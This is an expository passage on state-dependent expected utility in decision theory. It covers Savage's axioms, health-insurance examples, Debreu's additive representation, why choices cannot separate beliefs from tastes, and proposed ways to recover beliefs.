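# State-dependent expected utility over a general state space: beliefs, tastes and the continuity of utility

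## Savage's model and tastes that depend on the state

In decision theory, state-dependent expected utility is a theory of choice under uncertainty in which the value of an outcome may depend on the circumstances in which it occurs. Ordinary expected utility theory assigns a single value to each outcome and a probability to each contingency, then ranks options by their probability-weighted average value. It therefore treats a thousand dollars as worth the same to its owner in good health and in bad. This is harmless for many purposes but often not for insurance, because a policy moves money between circumstances in which money may be more or less useful.

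### States, outcomes and acts

The statistician Leonard Savage gave expected utility its standard foundation in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). His model has a set S of states, each of which fully describes how the uncertainty resolves. An event is a set of states. An act is a function f that assigns an outcome f(s) to every state s.

Savage illustrates his model with a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. There are two states, good and rotten. Breaking the egg into the bowl is an act that yields a six-egg omelet in the good state, and no omelet and the loss of five good eggs in the rotten state. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the five eggs but leaves a saucer to wash in either state.

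The only data are the person's preferences between acts. Savage proved that if these preferences satisfy seven axioms, which he numbered P1 to P7, then there are a probability P on events and a utility U on outcomes such that the person finds f at least as good as g exactly when

∫ U(f(s)) dP(s) ≥ ∫ U(g(s)) dP(s).

For an act that yields outcome x₁ on event E₁, x₂ on E₂ and so on up to xₙ on Eₙ, the integral is the sum P(E₁)U(x₁) + … + P(Eₙ)U(xₙ). The theorem derives both the probability and the utility from the person's preferences, so nobody has to ask the person for either. The probability is unique, and the utility is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

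In this formula, U depends on the state only through the outcome f(s). A state-dependent utility u(s, x) depends on both the state s and the outcome x, so the formula becomes ∫ u(s, f(s)) dP(s).

Savage also assumed, without listing it among his axioms, that every outcome is available in every state. In *Context-Dependent Utilities*, Gaifman and Liu (2015) point out that this is odd in his own example, where it requires an act that produces a good six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one. Sums of money cause less trouble, since a person can receive a thousand dollars in any state, but Gaifman and Liu object that a theory confined to money loses much of what made Savage's attractive. Most mathematical work on state-dependent utility assumes that outcomes are amounts of money.

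### Some vocabulary for infinitely many states

Savage's omelet example has two states, but his theorem needs infinitely many, which makes it necessary to specify which sets of states count as events. Suppose an illness will begin at some moment of the coming year, so that a state is a number s between 0 and 1. Let the events be all the sets made up of finitely many intervals, with a single point counting as an interval. This collection is an algebra, meaning that it contains S, the complement of each of its members and the union of any two. A sigma-algebra must also contain the union of every infinite sequence of its members. This collection is not a sigma-algebra, because each of the moments 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... is an event, but the set of all of them consists of infinitely many separate points and so is not an event.

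A function from states to amounts of money is measurable if, for any interval of amounts, the states in which its value lies in that interval form an event. A policy that pays 1,000·s dollars is measurable, since it pays between 200 and 500 dollars exactly when s lies between 0.2 and 0.5. A simple act takes only finitely many values. An example is a policy that pays 2,000 dollars if the illness begins in the first half of the year and 500 dollars otherwise.

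A probability P is finitely additive if P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B have no state in common. It is countably additive if the same holds for infinite sequences of disjoint events. If a whole number is drawn at random with every number equally likely, each number must have probability zero, yet the probability of drawing some number is one. Such a probability can be finitely additive but not countably additive. Savage thought such problems perfectly natural and knew of no argument that made countable additivity a requirement of reasonable belief, so he did not assume it.

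An event is null if changing the outcomes on it never changes a preference. In Savage's formula the null events are those with probability zero, such as the event that the illness begins at exactly s = 0.3 when P spreads evenly over the year. (Once utility may depend on the state, an event can also be null because the person would not care what happened in it.)

### Three of the axioms

P2 is the sure-thing principle. If two acts agree outside some event, the preference between them does not depend on what they yield outside it. Suppose two health policies have the same premium and pay nothing to a healthy person, but in illness one pays for a private room and the other pays cash. Someone who prefers the policy with the private room should still prefer it if both policies also paid the same bonus for staying healthy.

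Savage motivated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win. The businessman concludes that he should buy it without knowing who will win. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, stress that Savage treated this reasoning as a loose idea behind both P2 and P3, although most later writers use the name for P2 alone. Neither axiom implies the other, but Baccelli and Hartmann show that, given P1, each is equivalent to a form of reasoning by cases. For P2, the person compares the two acts on one case at a time while holding everything else fixed. For P3, each case fully determines the outcome, and the person compares outcomes.

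P3 requires that if a person prefers x to y when each is received for certain, she also prefers x to y on every event that is not null, whatever the act yields elsewhere. Savage considered someone who can buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. She prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water, which seems to violate P3. Savage replied that owning a bathing suit does not properly count as an outcome. The outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, and her ranking of those does not change with the location. This redescription saves P3, but Gaifman and Liu point out that it requires making sense of enjoying that swim in a state where there is no water.

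P4 requires that a person's choice of which event to bet on not depend on the size of the prize. Suppose he has a brown egg and a white egg and wins a dollar if the one he names turns out to be good. If he names the brown egg for a dollar, he should also name it for a penny. Only then can an observer infer from his choice that he thinks the brown egg is more likely to be good. Savage admitted that someone might choose differently for a penny because a penny is not worth careful thought, and he proposed to pretend that thinking takes no effort.

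Of the remaining axioms, P1 requires preference to be complete and transitive, and P5 requires some outcome to be strictly better than another. P6 requires that, for any strict preference between two acts, the states can be divided so finely that changing either act on any one piece leaves the preference intact. P7 extends the theory to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

### What money is worth in illness

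Health insurance is the usual example of a taste that depends on the state. Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2009), in *Approaches to Estimating the Health State Dependence of the Utility Function*, explain why illness could either lower or raise the value of an extra dollar. A sick person enjoys travel less, which lowers that value, but has more use for prepared meals and help with washing and dressing, which raises it. The best insurance equalises the value of the last dollar across states of health, so benefits should be smaller than a state-independent theory recommends if illness lowers the value of a dollar, and larger if illness raises it.

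A numerical example makes this concrete. A policyholder thinks that she will be ill next year with probability 1/4. Let x be the money she has left after medical bills, in thousands of dollars, and let

u(healthy, x) = x and u(ill, x) = 6√x.

When she is healthy, an extra unit of money always adds 1 to her utility. When she is ill, it adds about 3/√x, which is more than 1 when x is below 9 and less than 1 when x is above 9. The first few thousand buy care she badly needs, and after that she has less to spend money on.

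Without insurance she would have 13 if healthy and 6 if ill. An insurer offers her cover at a fair price, a premium of 1/4 for each unit paid out if she is ill. Her best choice is to buy 4 units, which leaves her with 12 if healthy and 9 if ill, for an expected utility of 13.5. Buying 7 units would leave her with 11.25 in both states, for a slightly lower expected utility of about 13.47. A risk-averse person with the same utility in both states would choose the equal amounts.

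Estimates conflict on whether illness raises or lowers the value of extra consumption. Those that Finkelstein and colleagues collected put the value of an extra dollar in illness between 8 percent and 155 percent of its value in health, and newer studies also disagree. Leive and Sun (2025), in *Fit to consume*, followed older Singaporeans through a monthly survey from 2015 to 2019. Spending on nondurable goods fell by about 10 percent when a person's health index dropped by one standard deviation, from which they infer that extra consumption is worth 3.5 percent more for each standard deviation of better health. Kanninen, Böckerman and Suoniemi (2025), in *Income–Well-Being Gradient in Sickness and Health*, compared the life satisfaction that the same people in Germany reported in sick and healthy years, and found the opposite sign. One possible explanation comes from De Donder, Lefebvre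 and colleagues (2026), who found in *Income Gradients in Health-State Dependence* that among older Europeans, illness lowers the value of extra consumption for people on low incomes and raises it at the very top of the income distribution. The average over a whole population could then have either sign. A theory of insurance must therefore allow both, and *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* (2026) lists health, life and disability insurance among the settings where a state-independent utility often fits badly.

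### Ordinal and cardinal state dependence

The policyholder prefers more money to less in both states. Going from 0 to 1 adds 1 to her utility in health and 6 in illness, while going from 0 to 9 adds 9 in health and 18 in illness. This is cardinal state dependence, meaning that the ranking of outcomes stays the same across states but the relative sizes of utility differences change. With ordinal state dependence the ranking itself changes, as it does for the bathing suit and the racket if one counts them as outcomes.

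P3 rules out only ordinal state dependence, where the ranking of outcomes changes with the state. It compares two outcomes on a single event, so it restricts only which of them is better there. Preferences satisfy P3, as the policyholder's do, whenever utility increases with money in every state, even if its curvature varies between states.

She violates P4. Offer her a prize if she turns out healthy, or the same prize if she turns out ill, and nothing otherwise.

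| Prize (thousands of dollars) | Expected utility of betting on health | Expected utility of betting on illness | Her choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3/4 × 1 = 0.75 | 1/4 × 6 = 1.5 | illness |
| 9 | 3/4 × 9 = 6.75 | 1/4 × 18 = 4.5 | health |

An observer who inferred her beliefs from her bets would conclude from the small prize that she expects to be ill and from the large one that she expects to be healthy, even though her belief is 1/4 in both cases.

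By the same reasoning, P4 holds only if the utility difference between two amounts of money in illness, divided by the difference between them in health, is the same for every pair of amounts. Here the ratio is 6 for 0 and 1, and 2 for 0 and 9. Let A be a part of the healthy event with probability α, and B a part of the ill event with probability β. The person prefers to bet on A when α/β is greater than the ratio, and on B when it is smaller. If two pairs of amounts have different ratios, one can choose A and B so that α/β falls between them. (Combining the health outcome with enough coin tosses gives events of nearly any size.) The person then prefers to bet on A for one pair and on B for the other, which violates P4. A constant ratio means that u(ill, x) = a·u(healthy, x) + b for some constants a and b. That is why Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's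 State Space*, following the economist Edi Karni, attribute cardinal independence mainly to P4. Their theorem, for outcomes in money, drops P4 and keeps the rest of Savage's axioms.

Wakker and Zank also explain why the distinction is easy to miss. Many economists use the framework of Anscombe and Aumann (1963), where outcomes are lotteries with known probabilities and utility is linear in those probabilities. If two linear functions rank all lotteries alike, they can differ only in their zero and unit. An axiom that ensures the same ranking in every state therefore also ensures cardinal independence. This does not follow for money in Savage's model, because utility there need not be linear in money.

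In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) objects to calling P3 "ordinal" and P4 "cardinal" independence. He imagines a husband whose wife faces a dangerous operation. In one version, the husband would become more cautious with money if she died, which violates only P4, much as the policyholder does. In another, he would become ascetic. His utility for money is x if she lives, which has probability 2/3, and −x if she dies. He prefers having 1 to having 0 overall, since 2/3 − 1/3 is positive, but prefers 0 to 1 in the event of her death, so he violates P3. He still satisfies P4, because −x is x times a constant and changing the prize never reorders his bets. Cardinal independence should imply ordinal independence, but here P4 holds without P3, so Baccelli proposes dropping the labels for these two axioms. The objection is logically correct, but it has little force where more money is better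 in every state, as in Wakker and Zank's setting, because that assumption rules out the ascetic.

Even together, P3 and P4 do not determine the constant a. A person who values every dollar half as much when ill as when healthy satisfies all of Savage's axioms, and makes exactly the same choices as someone who values money equally in both states but thinks illness less likely.

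## Finitely many states: why choices do not fix beliefs

When there are finitely many states and a person's utility may depend on the state, her choices determine, for each state, a function that gives the worth of every amount of money in that state. Gérard Debreu proved this in 1960. The function combines how likely she thinks the state is with how much she values money in it, and we cannot separate the two from her choices.

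### Debreu's theorem

Suppose there are n states, s₁ to sₙ, and outcomes are amounts of money, so that an act is a list of n amounts. Debreu's theorem, which Wakker and Zank restate for choice under uncertainty, concerns preferences that meet four conditions. Preference must be a weak order, which means complete and transitive, as in Savage's P1. It must be strictly monotonic, so that raising the amount on any event that is not null makes an act strictly better. It must satisfy the sure-thing principle. Finally, it must be continuous: if every act in a sequence is at least as good as f, and the amounts these acts pay converge to those of an act g, then g is also at least as good as f. (The same must hold with "at most as good".)

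If at least three states are not null, a preference meets these conditions exactly when there are continuous functions V₁, …, Vₙ such that the person finds f at least as good as g whenever

V₁(f(s₁)) + … + Vₙ(f(sₙ)) ≥ V₁(g(s₁)) + … + Vₙ(g(sₙ)),

and only then. Each Vⱼ is strictly increasing if the state sⱼ is not null, and constant if it is null.

The policyholder who thinks she will be ill with probability 1/4 has preferences of this form, with only two states. Multiplying her utilities by her probabilities gives V(healthy, x) = 0.75x and V(ill, x) = 1.5√x. Buying 4 units of cover takes her from 13 to 12 if she is healthy, which lowers V by 0.75, and from 6 to 9 if she is ill, which raises V by about 0.83. These two functions are enough to predict that she will buy the cover.

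A sum implies the sure-thing principle. If two acts pay the same amounts in some states, their sums have identical terms for those states, and these terms cancel when the acts are compared. The preference therefore depends only on the other states, so replacing the shared amounts with different shared amounts does not change it.

The converse is harder, because it requires building the functions from preferences alone. Take three states, none of them null, and write (x, y, z) for the act that pays x, y and z in them. Use an increase in the state 3 payment from 0 to 1 as the unit of measurement. Let x₀ = 0, and let x₁ be the payment in state 1 that makes up for forgoing this increase, so that (x₁, 0, 0) ~ (x₀, 0, 1), where ~ means indifference. Next find x₂ such that (x₂, 0, 0) ~ (x₁, 0, 1), and so on. Continuity ensures that each new amount exists as long as some payment in state 1 is large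 enough to compensate. The same procedure in state 2 gives y₀ = 0, y₁, y₂ and so on.

The steps in state 1 now all have the same worth when one measures them against state 3, and so do the steps in state 2. One still has to check that they have the same worth when one measures them against each other, starting from any point. This is where the sure-thing principle does its work:

- The acts in (xₖ₊₁, 0, 0) ~ (xₖ, 0, 1) agree in state 2, so putting yⱼ there in both leaves them indifferent: (xₖ₊₁, yⱼ, 0) ~ (xₖ, yⱼ, 1).
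- The acts in (0, yⱼ₊₁, 0) ~ (0, yⱼ, 1) agree in state 1, so putting xₖ there in both gives (xₖ, yⱼ₊₁, 0) ~ (xₖ, yⱼ, 1).
- Both left-hand acts are indifferent to (xₖ, yⱼ, 1), so (xₖ₊₁, yⱼ, 0) ~ (xₖ, yⱼ₊₁, 0).

One step up in state 1 therefore always compensates for one step down in state 2. If V₁(xₖ) = k and V₂(yⱼ) = j, the sum V₁ + V₂ ranks all acts on this grid correctly. A shorter rod, chosen so that two new steps make one old step, gives a finer grid, and continuity extends the functions to the amounts in between. Measuring amounts in state 3 against the steps in state 1 gives V₃.

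### Why two states need another condition

The argument used state 3 to compare steps in states 1 and 2. With only two states, there is no third state to use for this comparison, and the sure-thing principle adds almost nothing to strict monotonicity. If two acts agree in one state, strict monotonicity already ranks them by their outcomes in the other.

Consider a pessimist who ranks acts over two states by the sum of the two amounts plus the smaller of them, x + y + min(x, y). Her preferences are continuous and strictly monotonic, and they satisfy the sure-thing principle. Yet no sum V₁(x) + V₂(y) represents them, as these acts show:

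| Acts (amount in state 1, amount in state 2) | Her values for them |
| --- | --- |
| (1, 1) and (0, 3) | 3 and 3 |
| (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 5) | 5, 5 and 5 |
| (3, 3) and (1, 5) | 9 and 7 |

If a sum did represent her preferences, the indifference between (1, 1) and (0, 3) would mean that going from 0 to 1 in state 1 is worth as much as going from 1 to 3 in state 2. By the indifferences in the middle row, going from 1 to 3 in state 1 and going from 3 to 5 in state 2 would each be worth the same amount too. Starting from (1, 3), the first of these two steps leads to (3, 3) and the second to (1, 5), so she would have to be indifferent between (3, 3) and (1, 5), but she is not.

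The hexagon condition, one of the extra conditions that Wakker and Zank mention for two states, rules out this pattern. It requires that if (x₁, y₀) ~ (x₀, y₁) and (x₂, y₀) ~ (x₁, y₁) ~ (x₀, y₂), then (x₂, y₁) ~ (x₁, y₂). On a diagram, the other six acts form a hexagon around (x₁, y₁). With three or more states, the condition doesn't have to be assumed, because it follows from the sure-thing principle by the argument above.

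One can often avoid the two-state case by splitting a state according to something irrelevant, such as whether a coin lands heads. This does not give the pessimist an additive representation. If her preferences over the finer acts were still a continuous, strictly monotonic weak order, and neither half of the split state were null, they would violate the sure-thing principle. Otherwise, Debreu's theorem would represent them by a sum of functions, one for each of the three states. Adding the functions for the two halves would then represent her original preferences by a sum over two states, which is impossible.

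### What the choices leave open

Debreu's functions are nearly unique. If V₁, …, Vₙ represent a preference, then W₁, …, Wₙ also represent it in this way exactly when

Wⱼ = τⱼ + σVⱼ for every state,

where σ is a positive number common to all the states and each τⱼ is a constant for its own state. The construction shows where this freedom comes from. Choosing a longer or shorter rod changes σ, and choosing a different starting amount in a state changes its τⱼ.

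The scale must be common because choosing between acts involves trading money in one state against money in another. Doubling V(ill, x) but not V(healthy, x) would imply that the policyholder wants more insurance than she does. The constants can differ because adding 100 to V(ill, x) adds 100 to the value of every act and so changes no comparison. Her choices therefore show whether she would give up a little money when healthy for a little more when ill, but not whether she would rather be healthy with 6 than ill with 9, because no act lets her choose her health.

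Her choices do not reveal her probabilities either. Suppose Vⱼ = pⱼUⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of state j and Uⱼ is the utility of money in it. For any other probabilities qⱼ that are positive in every state, dividing each Vⱼ by qⱼ gives a new utility whose product with qⱼ is still Vⱼ, so the choices stay the same. Someone who thought illness had probability 1/2 and had utilities of 1.5x in health and 3√x in illness would buy the same insurance as the policyholder, because multiplying each utility by 1/2 gives the same products, 0.75x and 1.5√x. For this reason Wakker and Zank treat only the products as meaningful.

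In this example no probabilities would make the utility the same in both states, since one utility is a straight line and the other a curve. The problem remains when such probabilities do exist, as they do for someone who values every dollar half as much in illness. Suppose that next winter may be mild, ordinary or severe, and that an act pays a, b and c in these states. Here are three people who evaluate it:

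| | Beliefs (mild, ordinary, severe) | Utility of x in each state | Value of the act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | x, x, 2x | (a + b + 2c)/3 |
| Ben | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | x, x, x | (a + b + 2c)/4 |
| Cara | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | x, 18x, 36x | 0.9(a + b + 2c) |

Ann thinks the three winters equally likely, but money is worth twice as much to her in a severe one, when heating is expensive. Ben values money equally in every winter and thinks a severe one as likely as the other two together. Cara is nearly certain of a mild winter. All three rank acts by a + b + 2c, so they always make the same choices. They all satisfy P3 and P4, since each person's utilities in different states differ only by a constant factor. An observer who inferred probabilities using a single utility for all states would attribute Ben's beliefs to all three.

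In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) proves the general version for any finite number of non-null states. If a probability and a state-independent utility fit a person's choices, so does any other probability that is positive in every state, paired with a suitable state-dependent utility. For instance, one can always treat the states as equally likely. The probability in Savage's theorem is unique only among representations whose utility is the same in every state, and the theorem does not show that the person's utility actually has this property.

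Bets cannot establish even that an event has probability zero for someone. Baccelli imagines an expert on a country's politics who believes that a certain candidate will win but regards that victory as such a disaster that no payment would matter to her if it happened. She will not give up a penny in the event that he loses for any prize that depends on his winning. His victory is therefore null for her, and Savage's method would give it probability zero, although she expects it to happen. Baccelli calls an event cognitively null if the person gives it probability zero and conatively null if she does not care what she receives in it. From bets alone, an observer cannot tell which kind of null event he has found, and the only conclusion he can draw about probabilities is that an event that is not null has a positive one.

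### Which outcomes stay the same?

Savage's method compares two events by attaching the same prize to each, which assumes that one can recognise the same prize in different states. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) used exchange rates to show how much depends on that assumption. Baccelli gives a small version of their example, with an event E and two currencies, dollars and francs. A franc buys one dollar if E happens and two dollars if it does not.

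Suppose a person's utility is linear in money and she is indifferent between winning 100 dollars if E happens and winning 100 dollars if it does not. If amounts in dollars count as the same outcome in every state, her probability for E is 1/2. But if a dollar is worth one franc when E happens and half a franc when it does not, the same two bets pay 100 francs and 50 francs. An observer who treats amounts in francs as the same outcome in every state must then conclude that her probability for E is 1/3, because she needs twice the prize to bet on E.

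Both calculations use the same preferences over the same bets, and P3 and P4 hold in either currency. A guaranteed 100 dollars is a constant act for someone who counts in dollars, but for someone who counts in francs it is a bet that pays 100 francs if E happens and 50 otherwise. The observer's choice of currency determines which acts are constant, and therefore the probability.

With a nonlinear utility, P4 can hold in one currency and fail in the other. A person whose utility for x dollars is 1 − e⁻ˣ in every state satisfies P4 in dollars. Her utility for x francs is 1 − e⁻ˣ if E happens and 1 − e⁻²ˣ if it does not. These functions differ by more than a constant factor and a constant term, so for some pairs of events, which one she prefers to bet on depends on the size of the prize in francs. Savage's method would then find a probability only in dollars. That would still not show that a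 dollar is worth the same to her whether or not E happens, since a constant factor between her utilities in the two states cannot be detected from her choices.

Choosing the currency that buys the same goods in both states is sensible, but it relies on information about prices, which is not part of the person's preferences between acts. The person may also value the same goods differently in the two states. Few people, for example, would value a tank of heating oil equally in a mild winter and a severe one.

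Assuming fewer constant acts does not help either. Gaifman and Liu show that Savage's derivation of probability needs only two of them, one better than the other, which makes cases like the omelet much less of a problem. They also stress that constancy is a condition on a collection of acts rather than a property of a single act. The ranking of the acts in the collection must not depend on which event the person takes as given. In the currency example, nothing and 100 dollars meet this condition, and so do nothing and 100 francs, but the two pairs give different probabilities for E.

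Another idea, due to Frank Ramsey, is to find an event that works like a fair coin and measure other beliefs against it. For some later writers, an event qualifies if, for any prizes x and y, the person is indifferent between getting x if it happens and y if not, and getting y if it happens and x if not. E passes this test when the prizes are in dollars but fails it when they are in francs. Ramsey himself required that the person not care about the event in itself. Baccelli objects that this requirement is meant to make the utility of prizes the same whether or not the event happens, which is what was in doubt.

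### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

Baccelli used the example of a husband whose wife faces a dangerous operation to separate P3 from P4. Aumann had already put a case of this kind to Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987), and Jacques Drèze later published the correspondence in a collection of his own essays.

In Baccelli's retelling, the husband, Mr. Smith, may be a surgeon who knows the procedure well, so his wife wants to know what he thinks of her chances before she decides whether to have the operation. She asks a decision theorist to infer his opinion from his bets. The cautious husband violates P4, and the ascetic, who would prefer less money to more, violates P3, so in those versions the theorist can tell that something is wrong. Baccelli adds a version in which Mr. Smith satisfies all of Savage's axioms. He thinks survival and death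 equally likely, but without his wife he would enjoy everything half as much, so x dollars would have utility x if she lives and x/2 if she dies. A prize of 100 dollars then contributes 50 to his expected utility if he bets on her survival and only 25 if he bets on her death. Savage's method therefore gives her a 2/3 chance of survival, and she would base her decision on an opinion her husband does not hold.

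Savage replied, as he had about the bathing suit, that the outcomes in this case are misdescribed. For Mr. Smith, receiving 50 dollars with his wife alive and receiving 50 dollars with his wife dead are different outcomes with different utilities. Formally, an outcome becomes a pair (x, s) of an amount and a state, and Savage's theory then applies to acts that assign such pairs to states.

This answer is intuitively appealing, since being widowed is surely part of what happens to Mr. Smith. Baccelli raises two objections. First, every outcome must be available in every state, so Mr. Smith must now rank acts that give him 50 dollars and a living wife in the state in which she has died. Second, because every difference between states becomes a difference between outcomes, no case could count as state-dependent utility. Preferences could then never violate P3 or P4, even in ordinary cases such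 as health insurance.

The impossible acts are also a large majority. With two states, three quarters of the acts in the enlarged framework assign some state an outcome that cannot occur there. With three states, the share is 26 out of 27. Savage cannot discard these acts, because in the acts that remain, the pair (x, s) occurs only in state s. Its utility is then always multiplied by the probability of s, and again only the product affects choice. In this framework, any information about Mr. Smith's beliefs as distinct from his tastes must therefore come from his ranking of acts that nobody could carry out.

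### Convention or belief?

If many probabilities fit the same choices, it is unclear how to interpret the one paired with a state-independent utility. Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, regards it as the product of a convention. The axioms do not imply that utility is state-independent, and assuming that it is makes no difference to what anyone chooses. On this view, using Ben's probabilities for all three people in the winter example is like quoting prices in dollars rather than francs. The numbers are convenient, and using them does not hinder an observer who wants only to predict choices. The observer could equally well leave the functions Vⱼ undivided, as Wakker and Zank do. They accept that belief and taste are inseparable in choice and aim to build the theory on the combined values, which they also extend to infinitely many states.

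Philosophers who take preferences as fundamental can go further and deny that there are any facts about beliefs beyond the preferences themselves. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft on the philosopher Edward Elliott's website, describes these constructivists as treating a probability as a way to summarise a pattern of preferences. On this view, if Ann and Ben have the same preferences, attributing different beliefs to them only summarises those preferences in different ways.

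The draft defends the opposite, realist position, on which beliefs exist in the mind independently of preferences and help to cause them. A realist can accept that some differences between representations are only notation. Probabilities written on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 describe the same beliefs, just as metres and inches describe the same lengths. The draft's test is whether one fixed rule can translate the numbers for beliefs and another the numbers for utilities, each without reference to the other. Ann's and Ben's representations fail this test. Where Ben gives an outcome utility 10, Ann gives it 10 in a mild winter and 20 in a severe one, so no fixed rule can derive her utilities from his alone. Any two representations of the same choices with different probability distributions fail for the same reason. Each distribution adds up to 1, so the ratio between them must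 vary across states, and the ratio between the utilities must vary to compensate. The draft concludes that Ann's and Ben's representations describe different minds that make the same choices.

If this is right, there is a fact about whether someone is like Ann or like Ben, and calling Ben's probabilities a convention would be a mistake about anyone like Ann. But the argument does not show that people are usually like Ben. We can treat the state-independent representation as a record of someone's beliefs only if we have reason to think that each outcome is worth the same to them in every state. This assumption is often reasonable. We can learn a good deal about what a neutral spectator expects from a bet of a few dollars on tomorrow's football match, because the result will hardly change what he can do with the money. The assumption is much less reasonable when the states involve illness,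 a severe winter or the death of a wife.

Baccelli rejects the argument that state-independent utility should be the default because it is simpler. He argues that simplicity can justify an approximation that later observations might correct, but no observed choice between acts could count against this assumption. He adds that economics as a whole does not need the assumption, since insurance theory has long worked without it, and that only the attempt to infer beliefs from bets seems to require it. He grants that the state-independent representation generally predicts choices as well as any other, but this does not help someone like Mrs. Smith, who wants to know her husband's opinion, not predict his bets.

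## Extra information that can recover beliefs

Savage admitted in a letter to Aumann that state-dependent utility was a serious problem for his theory, but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas 2025, *Belief identification by proxy*). Economists had started looking for something better ten years earlier and are still proposing new methods.

Ordinary choices reveal only the product of probability and utility in each state. To separate the two, an observer needs a common unit, meaning a gain in one state that he knows is worth exactly as much to the person as some gain in another. Her choices show how much weight she puts on each of these gains, and the ratio of the weights is the ratio of the probabilities. Most methods either assume such a unit or collect a new kind of choice to find one.

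### Two outcomes with a fixed value

Suppose we assume that outcome a has utility 1 in every state and outcome b has utility 0 in every state. Let V be any additive representation of the person's preferences. By the uniqueness result for such representations, V can differ from her expected utility only in its unit σ and its zero τ. For any event A, this gives

V(b) = τ, V(a) = σ + τ, and V(a on A, b elsewhere) = σP(A) + τ.

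Subtracting V(b) removes τ, and dividing by V(a) − V(b) removes σ:

P(A) = (V(a on A, b elsewhere) − V(b)) / (V(a) − V(b)).

Everything on the right comes from choices. The assumption about a and b does not, and the answer depends on it. Take the policyholder who thinks illness has probability 1/4, and whose choices reveal the functions 0.75x for health and 1.5√x for illness. Let b be no money at all, and try several amounts for a:

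| a (thousands of dollars) | Gain in V if a replaces b in health | Gain in V if a replaces b in illness | Resulting P(ill) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| 9 | 6.75 | 4.5 | 2/5 |
| 36 | 27 | 9 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 75 | 15 | 1/6 |

Only the third row gives her actual belief, because 36 is the only positive amount with the same utility in both states (6√36 = 36). Her choices are the same in every row, and the probabilities always add up to 1 because V is a sum of contributions from separate events, so the observer cannot tell from the calculation that the other rows are wrong. This additivity also allows the formula to be used to construct a measure on events that need not be interpreted as a belief.

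The assumption is slightly stronger than necessary, because only the difference in utility between a and b has to be the same in every state. The amounts 4 and 16 would also give 1/4, since going from 4 to 16 adds 12 to her utility whether she is healthy or ill. But an observer could not tell from her choices between ordinary acts to use this pair rather than 0 and 9.

### Influence over the state

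In Savage's theory, the person cannot affect which state occurs. In 1961, Jacques Drèze proposed using cases in which she can. Economists call such influence moral hazard, a term from insurance, where people with generous cover may take less care to avoid a loss. Drèze developed the theory in *Decision theory with moral hazard and state-dependent preferences*, a chapter of the collection in which he published Aumann's letter.

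Suppose a person can bring about any probability distribution p over states in a set Θ by her own behaviour, which the observer does not see. She values an act f at the largest expected utility she can reach with it, the maximum of Σ p(s)u(s, f(s)) over p in Θ. If a coin will decide which of two acts she holds, she would rather see it land before she decides how to behave. Drèze therefore weakened an axiom of Anscombe and Aumann that makes people indifferent to when the coin lands, and required only that they never strictly prefer to find out late.

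To see how influence reveals beliefs, suppose the policyholder has a 1/4 chance of illness if she looks after herself and a 1/2 chance if she does not. Looking after herself takes no money or effort. Whether she does so depends on how bad illness is, so the level of her utility now matters as well as the differences. Let u(ill, x) be 6√x − 10, while u(healthy, x) is still x.

She looks after herself whenever an act leaves her better off healthy than ill, and we can tell from her trades when she does. If she has 30 when healthy, she will give up 2 of it to raise her money in illness from 16 to 25. If she has only 12 when healthy, she will give up 6 for the same increase, because she is now better off ill and no longer takes care. She switches where her utility is equal in the two states, for instance at 14 in health and 16 in illness, and again at 20 and 25. Going from 14 to 20 in health must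 therefore be worth as much to her as going from 16 to 25 in illness, which gives a common unit for utility in the two states. When she takes care, she gives up 2 in health for the gain in illness, a third of the equivalent 6, so her odds of illness are 1 to 3 and its probability is 1/4. When she does not, she gives up the full 6, so the odds are even.

Drèze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, prove a general representation theorem with a closed convex set Θ. Choices identify Θ uniquely if it is full-dimensional, meaning that the person can shift the probabilities in every direction that keeps their sum at 1. Otherwise they identify it only in part. The same holds for the utility. Suppose the policyholder also faces an earthquake that she can do nothing about. Her choices still show how likely she thinks illness is compared with health if there is no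 earthquake. But they would be the same if she valued money after an earthquake twice as much and thought an earthquake correspondingly less likely. For such cases Drèze and Rustichini resort to hypothetical preferences.

Many interesting beliefs concern things the person cannot influence. Tsakas adds that the method cannot identify beliefs about facts that are already settled, such as whether a patient has a disease. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, defends part of the approach, arguing that moral hazard can be compatible with Savage's framework. But he also concludes that moral hazard does not in general suffice to identify beliefs, which is consistent with the earthquake case.

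Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* combines influence with information. In this model people choose an action and a bet after receiving a signal, and an observer can tell from their choices which bets have constant utility. If a bet is worth the same to someone whatever happens, news about what is likely to happen should not change its value to her. The observer can use such bets in place of a and b in the formula, without assuming that any amount of money has constant utility.

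### Choices under a hypothetical probability

The observer could also ask the policyholder what she would choose if she thought the states had different, specified probabilities. At present she would give up 2 when healthy to have 9 instead of 4 when ill. If she thought illness had probability 1/2, she would give up 6. Her tastes are the same in both cases, so the threefold difference must come from the odds. Since a probability of 1/2 means even odds, her actual odds of illness are 1 to 3.

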